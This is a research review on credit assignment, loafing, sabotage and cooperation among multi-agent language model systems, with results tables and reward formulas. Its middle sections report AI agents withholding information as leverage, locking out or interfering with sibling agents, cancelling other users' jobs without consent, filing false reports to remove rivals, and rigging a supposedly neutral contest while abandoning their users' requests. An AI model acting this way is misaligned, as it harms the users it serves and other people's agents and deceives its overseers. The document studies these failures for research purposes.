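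It did not always prevent laziness. In one task, two agents fetched items from the far side of a map through a single narrow corridor, and one of them still became lazy when each had its own weights. Agents that shared weights and received a label for their role learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights helps because if two agents follow the same policy, one can't always work while the other never does. The role label weakens this protection, since the policy can learn to behave differently under each label.

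### ReMA's idle reasoner

Language model agents that share weights usually get such labels from their system prompts, as ReMA's planner and reasoner do. The two take turns until they reach an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that, after training, the reasoner often returned blank text or just repeated the planner's message, leaving the planner to solve the problem.

To measure how much an agent contributed, they blocked all attention to the tokens of one of its messages and compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. They quantified the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If blocking a message barely changes the predictions, the message had little influence.

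Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner. The added instruction against trivial replies narrowed the gap but did not restore the reasoner's original influence. Accuracy on MATH500 changed too little across these three conditions to support a strong conclusion, since the drop after training was only three problems out of 500. The influence measured during training is stronger evidence. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

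However, a message can influence the next one without being useful, and it can be useful with little influence. A wrong plan can have great influence, while a checker that correctly writes "no errors found" may have very little. The measure suits ReMA because the transcripts show that the reasoner's messages were blank or repetitive when its scores were low.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how ReMA's training software averages over turns. The software multiplies each turn's update by $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of turns in the rollout. Suppose two rollouts succeed with an advantage of +1, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn in the short rollout gets a weight of 0.5, and each turn in the long one gets 0.17. Early in training, rollouts with blank or repetitive replies had fewer turns, so each turn in their successes got more weight.

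This explanation is incomplete, because the factor also applies to failures. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises a short failed rollout less than a long one, but their theorem implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, each turn in the two-turn rollout gets −0.5 and each turn in the six-turn rollout gets −0.17. If short and long rollouts succeed equally often, the larger rewards and penalties for short ones cancel out on average. The factor favours idleness only if short rollouts succeed more often than the average attempt at the same question. That is plausible, since attempts that run into trouble probably take more turns, but then the averaging strengthens an existing tendency rather than creating one.

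### Paying for influence

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes to ReMA. It stops dividing by the number of turns. It adds a bonus for influence, which the software estimates by removing a message from the history and checking how the probability of the next message changes. It averages this estimate over messages with nearly the same meaning in other rollouts, so that the result depends less on one choice of words. (The published formula subtracts the two log-probabilities in the order that would penalise influence, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.)

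The third change lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a bonus if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. Both bonuses have a weight of 0.1, while the advantage from the final answer has a weight of 1.

Zhang and colleagues also removed each change in turn from the 7-billion-parameter system. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

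| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Still dividing by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence bonus | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

The influence bonus made the largest difference on three of the four benchmarks and tied for the largest on AIME24. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 6.7-point gap there amounts to two problems. The 7-point drop on the much larger OlympiadBench is more convincing.

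Across seven maths benchmarks, ReMA averaged 51.97 per cent, compared with 50.24 for the same pipeline without training, 55.08 for one model trained alone with GRPO, and 58.43 for Dr. MAMR. With 14-billion-parameter models, the single agent scored 58.05, ReMA 57.24 and Dr. MAMR 62.49. Adding a second agent to the trained system therefore lowered the score with ReMA but raised it with Dr. MAMR. Part of Dr. MAMR's gain may come from the examples, prepared with GPT-4o, that the model first needed to learn restarts.

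Removing the division by turns changes only how much each turn counts, but the influence bonus changes what the agents learn to do, because it rewards an agent for affecting its teammate whether or not the effect is good. If the bonus has a small weight, the reward for a correct answer should usually outweigh it, but with a large weight, a reasoner could get more reward by sending the planner in a new direction than by confirming a sound plan.

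### When safety is nobody's task

Credit rules cannot explain idleness or carelessness in agents that never trained together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from five finished Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. In each team, one manager split the job into eight modules and assigned one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another.

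In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the task described as fatal if missed. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

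Teams made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views, goals that again conflicted. A model's gap on the first task was a poor guide to its gap on this one, since Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

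Several remedies failed to close the sepsis gap. Srinivasan and colleagues had coders review one another's work, gave each coder its own reviewer, and had the manager review everything. None of these worked reliably, even when they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The gap also remained when they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, and when they required coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with the two newest models.

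The most effective approach was to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone before dividing the work. The table shows the average improvement in safety score over the ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
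| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The improvements from the group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on news were not statistically significant. On news, even the lead and the document together recovered only about two thirds of the average gap. The same combination also worked best in a third test, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. The gap in that test was clear mainly for Opus 4.1.

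To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. Agents in teams did each of these less often. In a regression, controlling for the three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage on sepsis by 84 per cent, from 24.1 points to 3.9. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it.

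The same analysis accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap on news, which was not statistically significant. In the ordinary news teams, an agent noticed the harm in just 7 per cent of runs on average, compared with 27 per cent on sepsis. The sepsis figure also needs some caution, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but not the testing and fixing, so something else about a run could have affected both these behaviours and the score. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

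Nobody had the task of checking the whole program. These results don't show that the coders worked less hard, since each had a module to write, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. The missing check may also explain why a general instruction to care about safety did less than giving one agent the job and the authority to do it.

### Less effort, or the same answer?

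A group can perform worse than its size suggests even when every member makes a full effort. The members may all produce the same answer, which makes most of them redundant, or each may work out an answer and then abandon it to agree with the others. These explanations don't fit the sepsis teams well, because the coders wrote different modules and could not see one another's opinions. They fit two other 2026 studies better than loafing does, although those studies take their names from research on human effort and responsibility.

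Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, ran 22,500 trials in which a model attempted a problem after its prompt described the view of up to five other models. The peers were invented, and their view was always wrong. With two peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 to 43 per cent on GAIA, a set of problems for AI assistants, and from 100 to 23 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. On a third benchmark it fell from 98 to 9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also fell sharply, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing with any number of peers.

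Shehata and Li call the failures "cognitive loafing", but they also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. In one set of trials with two peers, the reasoning was valid in 68 per cent of trials and the final answer was right in only 23 per cent. So in at least 45 per cent of those trials, the model reasoned its way to a valid conclusion but gave a different answer. Loafing could explain at most the 32 per cent in which the reasoning was not valid, and a wrong suggestion in the prompt could have caused some of those failures too.

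The order of the peers' names also affected accuracy. In one case, swapping two names raised it from 37 to 61 per cent. The model may have given extra weight to the first peer listed, at least when that peer seemed authoritative. Free-riding explains the result less well, because it should depend on the number of peers rather than their order. Shehata and Li say that their design cannot separate diffusion of responsibility from pressure to conform.

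Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied real groups of up to 30 models. The Ringelmann effect is the finding, from 1913, that people contribute less individually as their group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna asked how many independent agents a team of $N$ is worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

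$\rho$ measures how much the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If $\rho$ is 0.85, a team of 30 is worth about 1.2 independent agents. That is close to the measured result for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters debating hard multiple-choice questions. On maths problems with open answers, 30 debating agents were worth about 1.8 independent agents.

The formula does not measure effort, so a low value could mean that agents stopped trying or that they tried and agreed. Other results favour the second explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, the agents gave nearly identical answers even before communicating, as one would expect from copies of one model. On the maths problems, $\rho$ rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after the agents read one another's answers. Individual agents also became more accurate, with corrections outnumbering new mistakes by 8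 percentage points.

A control condition makes loafing still less likely. Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the peers' answers with answers of the same length to unrelated questions. If agents did less work because they seemed to have company, they should have done less here too. Instead, 30 agents were worth about 6 on the maths problems, about the same as when each agent reviewed only its own earlier answer. The loss came from reading relevant answers, not from the presence of other agents' text.

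Bertalanič and Fortuna found that changing how agents communicated did not raise the performance ceiling of debating teams made up of identical models. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different models, such as Qwen, Llama and Ministral, raised it. Different models make different mistakes, so each can contribute something the others don't.

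## Sabotage and withheld help

Sabotage is an action that lowers a teammate's results, or help deliberately withheld with the same effect. It differs from idleness, which only fails to add to the team's result. The same damage can have other causes. Suppose a tester needs a file that only the coder has, and the coder never sends it. If the coder overlooked the request, it was incompetent. If fetching the file would have used up tokens that the coder needed for its own work, it refused to sacrifice that work to help. If the coder's user had told it to keep the file private, the two agents had incompatible tasks. The evidence for sabotage is strong only if the coder understood the request, could have sent the file without compromising its own task, and held it back anyway.

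Agents can also ruin one another's work without meaning to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer protocol helps when an agent overlooks requests, but when two tasks are incompatible, somebody has to decide which matters more. A new credit rule helps mainly when the reward gives agents a reason to harm one another.

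### When pay depends on rank

In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed firms that pay workers by rank, as when two managers compete for one promotion. Each worker's output is effort $e$ plus luck. The one with the higher output receives $W_1$ and the other receives the smaller sum $W_2$. Worker $i$ beats worker $j$ with probability

$$P = F(e_i - e_j)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the difference in their luck. Only the gap between the two matters, so lowering a rival by one point is worth as much as rising by one.

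Lazear studied that problem in 1989. If workers can damage one another's output, a worker gains from doing a little more damage as long as $(W_1-W_2)\,f(e_i-e_j)$ exceeds the cost of doing it, where $f$ is the density of $F$. A smaller gap between the prizes weakens the motive for sabotage but also the motive to work. Lazear concluded that firms have a reason to pay workers more equally when those workers depend on one another's cooperation.

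A designer can set up such a contest by accident. GRPO needs a group of scores to compare, and a rollout with four coders provides four. Suppose the designer compares each coder's score with the average of its three teammates' scores. One coder finds a bug in a library that all four use. It scores 6 whether or not it tells the others, but they each score 8 if it tells them and 5 if it doesn't. The table compares one rollout of each kind.

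| | Tells the others | Keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Coder's own score | 6 | 6 |
| Team total | 30 | 21 |
| Own score minus teammates' average | −2 | +1 |
| Own score minus its average over both rollouts | 0 | 0 |
| Team total minus its average over both rollouts | +4.5 | −4.5 |

If the coder is scored against its teammates, keeping quiet gains it three points and loses the team nine, so training makes it more likely to keep quiet. If the coder's scores are compared only with its own scores from other rollouts, keeping quiet makes no difference, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. With a shared reward, training favours telling its teammates what it knows.

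Comparing a coder agent's score with its teammates' scores in the same rollout can reward the coder for withholding help, because its silence lowers their scores. The coder's own scores from other rollouts are a safe baseline if each rollout runs in a separate environment. If eight rollouts shared one database, an agent in one could raise its relative score by damaging the data the other seven used.

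In a team of $K$ agents, lowering one teammate's score by a point raises an agent's relative score by $1/(K-1)$. For a pair, that is a full point, as in the promotion contest. In a team of four it is a third of a point, but breaking something that all three teammates use earns a full point if each of them loses a point. The relative scores always add to zero, so one agent can gain only if another loses. Designers of some debate systems deliberately make the contest zero-sum, but in a pipeline that needs its agents to help one another, this works against the team objective.

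As with individual rewards, mixing in some of the team score can restore the motive to help. Here a weight of just over a quarter on the team total is enough.

### Free help that doesn't arrive

In the example, helping leaves the coder's own score unchanged. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether language models in that position would help anyway. Ten copies of one model worked in a simulated company for twenty rounds. The company had 100 pieces of information spread among the agents, and a public directory listed who held each piece. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents could request information, send it and submit tasks without limit or penalty, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent.

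A completed task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, but the prompt told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. If $R_i$ is agent $i$'s revenue, the prompt asked each agent to maximise

$$W=\sum_j R_j$$

Sending a piece can raise $W$ but doesn't change the sender's $R_i$. A selfish agent would therefore be indifferent between sending and withholding it, while an agent that followed the instruction would send every piece it was asked for.

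A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each task when it was ready. Of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, 161, and GPT-4.1-mini the fewest, 12. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, while the smaller o3-mini completed 103. The models' general ability, as ranked on a public leaderboard, barely correlated with how many tasks they completed, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

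A low total could mean that agents would not send information or that they could not organise their requests. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece, and the agents only answered requests and submitted tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only made requests and submitted tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the simple program's 204 tasks. Its last column gives the change in ordinary output when agents earned a bonus for sharing.

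| Model | Ordinary runs | Requests automated | Answers automated | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | −4.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +9.6% |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +190.7% |
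| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +20.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it only had to answer and badly when it had to ask, so its problem was competence. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could ask and submit almost perfectly, but their output was below 20 per cent when it depended on their answers. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models failed to cooperate.

The evidence that a model deliberately withheld information is strongest for o3. Agents wrote down private thoughts each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though nothing in the simulation could be bought or sold. It seems to have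 held information back to trade it rather than to make its teammates fail, but they still lost their tasks.

The evidence is weak for o3-mini. Only 0.1 per cent of its thoughts contained such phrases, and it answered about 95 per cent of requests in the main ordinary runs. Its output also fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the software took over the requests, which unwillingness alone can't explain. The software asked every holder of a missing piece in every round, so the number of messages may have overwhelmed the model.

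### A bonus for sharing

Yadav and colleagues then offered agents $1,000 for each piece they truthfully sent, a tenth of the payment for a task, so even a selfish agent had a reason to help. The number of tasks o3 completed rose from 34 to 100, while the two models that already cooperated well changed little.

Part of o3's gain came from better execution. The share of requests it answered rose only from 60 to 69 per cent, whereas the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45 to 77 per cent. But when a task needs four pieces, even the small increase in answers would raise the chance of getting all four from 13 to 22 per cent, if each request succeeded independently.

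Two other prompt changes complicate the explanation. Spelling out the steps (request what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) raised GPT-5-mini's output by 99 per cent, more than the bonus did. Uncertainty about how to cooperate may have limited that model as much as unwillingness did. Hiding information about the other agents raised o3-mini's output by 29 per cent, also more than the bonus did. Seeing everyone's revenue may have encouraged rivalry, but the change also removed system messages and the agents' memory of their own thoughts, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

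These models date from 2025, but newer ones also fail to pass on information, even when there is no bargaining. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. People in such groups also tend not to mention facts that only they know, or to drop them once the others agree. An agent's failure to mention a fact is therefore poor evidence of sabotage unless something shows that the agent knew the fact mattered and withheld it.

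Outside such simulations, helping usually means giving something up. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how much consideration five recent models showed for other models across seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more when helping meant giving up less. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed more towards models from their own family. If this favoritism carries over to teamwork, mixing models could make agents less helpful to one another, even though it helped the debating teams of Bertalanič and Fortuna.

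### Three agents, one backend

Sometimes agents damage one another's work because no outcome can satisfy all of their instructions. In the report that describes the job queues, Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model the same Python backend and told each to rewrite it in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

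All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised their own work. Anthropic classified the endings as force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; truce, when all agreed on a resolution; or no settlement. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

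Mythos 5 had a high rate of truces, but in some episodes one of its agents locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. In several others, the agents settled the matter with a performance contest between their three versions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, so a truce between agents can leave most of their users with nothing they wanted.

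The agents in this experiment got their goals from instructions, and Anthropic did not vary a trained reward, so the results can't show which credit rule would have prevented the conflict. A shared reward for a working backend would not have been enough either, because the agents would still have had three contradictory orders. Someone had to choose the language, or the agents had to stop and ask, as some eventually did.

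Competition doesn't always lead to attack, either. In a pricing game from the same report, rival sellers agreed on prices instead.

### Agents that serve different users

Agents can get in one another's way even when their users' goals don't contradict each other. Paliskara and colleagues studied users who wanted different things from the same limited resource but could have compromised. They compared teams, in which each user had a separate agent, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. In 77 scenarios, agents shared a token budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best achievable outcome. Agents in the teams could send messages.

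| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator carried out a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The token budget gave agents the clearest opportunity for sabotage. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. In one scenario the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. Any agent could stop or shrink any other agent's jobs. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen did this without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and zero for Opus 5 agents. The software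 logged each action, but a Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and nobody checked its judgments against a human's.

Episodes with this kind of interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, probably because stopping a job of little value freed tokens for a more valuable one. So an act that lowers a teammate's results can still raise the team's score, and a shared reward would then reinforce it. But a researcher whose job was cancelled by someone else's agent is still worse off. If the designer cares about how results are distributed among researchers, or about agents asking before they cancel a job, the team objective $G$ has to include those concerns.

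Inaction was more common in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents fell from 82 to 25 per cent.

In the group orders, one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65 to 77 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, some agent made a change that went against the request. Missed messages seem to explain much of this. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the request was in its context in only 47 to 67 per cent of episodes. The order met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when that agent could see it and 19 to 36 per cent when it could not. Of the failed episodes with Opus 5, 73 per cent succeeded on a rerun that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 per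 cent on an ordinary rerun. Unread messages don't explain every failure, since about a third or more of the requests that the agent could see still went unmet.

At the clinic, agents moved other patients' appointments too rarely. The calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment and rebooking it for another time. When Opus 5 agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving anyone. New instructions, including a rule against sending urgent patients to any alternative to a same-day visit, raised the rate at which both patients got a suitable appointment from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator. Penalising every act that sets back another user would make this problem worse.

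### False reports against rivals

One defence against sabotage is to let agents report one another, but an agent can also use a report to sabotage a rival. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulations where agents marketed products on social media, competed to give the best chatbot answers, or fished in a common lake. The total reward was limited, so one agent's gain came at the others' expense. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest system, whoever was reported was removed and earned nothing from then on.

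Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some had instructions to win at all costs. Others came from a model that Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, data unrelated to reporting or competition. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these fine-tuned agents filed a much larger share of false reports than agents fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad actors stated in their reasoning that they were using reports to eliminate competitors, while none of the good agents did.

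The same fine-tuned agents mostly told the truth about fishing. In a marketing contest, removing any rival frees votes, but in a common lake the rival worth removing is the one that takes too many fish, and that agent is usually guilty. In both settings the agents did what earned them more reward, much as tournament theory predicts.

The theory also predicts that an agent gains less from sabotaging one rival in a larger field. If 64 users each cast one vote among 16 equally popular agents, removing one agent raises each remaining agent's share from 4 votes to about 4.27. With 64 agents, the share rises only from 1 to about 1.02. Yet the rate of false reports did not change much between 16 and 64 agents. Perhaps any gain is enough to prompt a false report when reporting has no downside, or perhaps the models' decisions did not depend on the exact size of the gain.

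Having a small model check each report before removing anyone improved the results in all twelve combinations of simulation and bad actor. A false report still cost its author nothing, however. When the system removed authors of rejected reports, it also punished honest mistakes, and in one combination it did worse than choosing at random. The most dependable system tracked each agent's reliability:

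$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of an agent's reports that the checker has upheld, $f$ is the number it has rejected, and $k$ sets how heavily rejections count. A new agent starts at 0.67, just enough for a single report to trigger a check. With $k=3$, one false report lowers this to 0.33, and the agent needs six accurate reports to recover. A second false report, with no accurate ones, lowers it to 0.17. This system ranked first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations.

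The same weakness could affect a pipeline in which agents grade one another and the grades feed into training. If an agent gains when a teammate's score falls, it has an incentive to grade unfairly, so the pipeline needs a separate reward for accurate grading.

### Could training teach sabotage?

None of these researchers trained language models on a reward that rose when a teammate did worse. Yadav and colleagues, Anthropic, and Paliskara and colleagues used already trained models and changed their prompts or surroundings. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some agents, but on unrelated examples, and the competition was described only in the agents' context. It remains untested whether training language model agents on individual rewards would lead them to sabotage one another.

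The closest training results, from the teams of Jha and colleagues and from Urgun and Gungor's kitchen, concern only withheld help, not active damage. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what agents do in their rollouts, so it can't reinforce interference in an agent that never interferes with a teammate. But GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs several times per episode without being trained to. If this left more of the budget for an agent's own jobs, an individual reward would make such interference more likely.

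To test this, researchers would need to train the same pipeline separately on the team's score, on each agent's own score, and on each agent's score relative to its teammates. They would need to give the agents real ways to damage one another's work and count how often the agents used them. They would also need to move the trained agents to a team with a shared reward and count again, because customers may use a model in a different kind of team from the one it was trained in.

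## Difference rewards

A difference reward pays an agent according to how much worse the team would have done without it. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea at NASA for large groups of simple learning agents. Let $z_i$ be what agent $i$ does, $z_{-i}$ what all the other agents do, and $c_i$ a default that takes the place of $z_i$, such as an empty message. The difference reward is

$$D_i = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})$$

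The wonderful life utility got its name because it resembles the change in the team's score if the agent "had never existed", as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* puts it.

### Same goal, less noise

Suppose agent $i$ switches from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ while the others carry on as before. The second term of $D_i$ doesn't contain $z_i$, so it cancels:

$$D_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(z_i, z_{-i})$$

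A switch that raises the agent's reward by three points therefore raises the team's score by three points. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call a reward aligned in this way "factored". The property holds for any default. Even if the default plan for every maths problem were "the answer is 7", the Thinker's possible plans would still rank in the same order.

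Training on $D_i$ also moves the agent in the same direction, on average, as training on the shared reward. Write $b_i$ for the second term. For any fixed behaviour of the other agents, its contribution to agent $i$'s average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_i \nabla \log \pi_i(z_i)\big] = b_i \sum_{z_i} \pi_i(z_i)\,\frac{\nabla \pi_i(z_i)}{\pi_i(z_i)} = b_i \nabla \sum_{z_i} \pi_i(z_i) = b_i \nabla 1 = 0$$

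The last step works because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1. So $b_i$ is a baseline, like the average that GRPO subtracts, and changes only how noisy the update is. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this slightly, because it can give some questions more weight than others.)

This limits what a difference reward can fix. If the grader is weak, agents learn to exploit it just as they would under a shared reward. A team can also get stuck on the same inferior choices. In the earlier game, where both agents settle on B for 7 points although both choosing A would bring 10, an agent that switches alone loses 7 under either reward.

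Difference rewards can still reduce noise substantially. In the earlier team of 101 agents, where the score is the number that succeed, training on a shared reward discourages about 46 per cent of an agent's successes. If the default contribution is 0, $D_i$ is 1 when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails, so training on $D_i$ never discourages a success.

Tumer and Wolpert tried a harder version of this problem. Each of 100 agents decided whether to include one imprecise measuring device in a set, and the team tried to get the set's average error close to zero. Over 1,000 runs, agents trained on the shared score struggled to learn. Agents trained on a difference reward outperformed both them and a greedy search, and their lead over the search grew to as much as a factor of twenty with 1,000 agents.

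### Either agent, or both

Two small cases show what the rule does when agents' contributions overlap. In both, the team scores 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a removed agent contributes nothing.

| Case | Team score | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent suffices, both succeed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either agent suffices, only agent 1 succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
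| Both agents are needed, both succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, each agent gets nothing because the other would have succeeded alone. This gives training the right information, even though it looks unfair. If the agents succeed independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the team's expected score is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, which rises by $1-p_2$ for each unit of $p_1$. Agent 1's expected difference reward is $p_1(1-p_2)$, which rises at the same rate. When agent 2 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, raising agent 1's success rate by ten percentage points raises the team's by only one.

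The zeros are misleading as a measure of merit, because a designer who removed every agent with no credit would remove the whole team. Shapley shares would give each agent half a point, because they average each agent's marginal contribution over the orders in which the agents could have joined.

Overlap also becomes a problem when agents are penalised for the tokens they use. Suppose two agents attempt a task that needs only one success, each independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and each receives a penalty of 0.15 for working. The second agent adds only 0.09 to the score, so each gains by stopping while the other works. If both stop in the same update, the score falls from 0.99 to 0. Adding the same penalty to a shared reward would have the same effect. A designer who wants a backup agent has to define $G$ so that the backup adds more to it than the penalty takes away.

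When both agents are needed, the removal term is always zero, so the difference reward $D_i$ equals the shared reward $G$ and keeps all of its noise. The same is true of a ten-step chain in which every step must succeed. Using a default other than removal can help.

### Choosing the default

Instead of removing an agent, the designer can compare its action with the average of what it might have done:

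$$D_i = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - \sum_{z_i'} \pi_i(z_i')\,G(z_i', z_{-i})$$

Tumer and Wolpert call this version the aristocrat utility, and it did best in their test with measuring devices. The table shows why it can be less noisy. It gives agent 1's training signal when both agents are needed and each succeeds half the time.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team score | Team score minus its average | Difference from average action |
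|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 1 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

When agent 2 fails, agent 1 cannot change the outcome, so its difference reward in the last column is zero. Both signals are on average 0.5 higher when agent 1 succeeds than when it fails, but the mean square is 0.188 for the team signal and 0.125 for the difference reward.

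The average is hard to calculate because it requires scores for actions that the agent never took. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained a critic to estimate them. Their method, COMA, takes the critic's value for the joint action and subtracts its average value over agent $i$'s alternatives:

$$A_i = Q(s, z) - \sum_{z_i'} \pi_i(z_i' \mid h_i)\,Q\big(s, (z_i', z_{-i})\big)$$

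Here $s$ is the full state, which the critic can use during training, and $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed. The critic computes values for all of an agent's actions in one pass, so COMA needs no extra simulations and no hand-picked default action.

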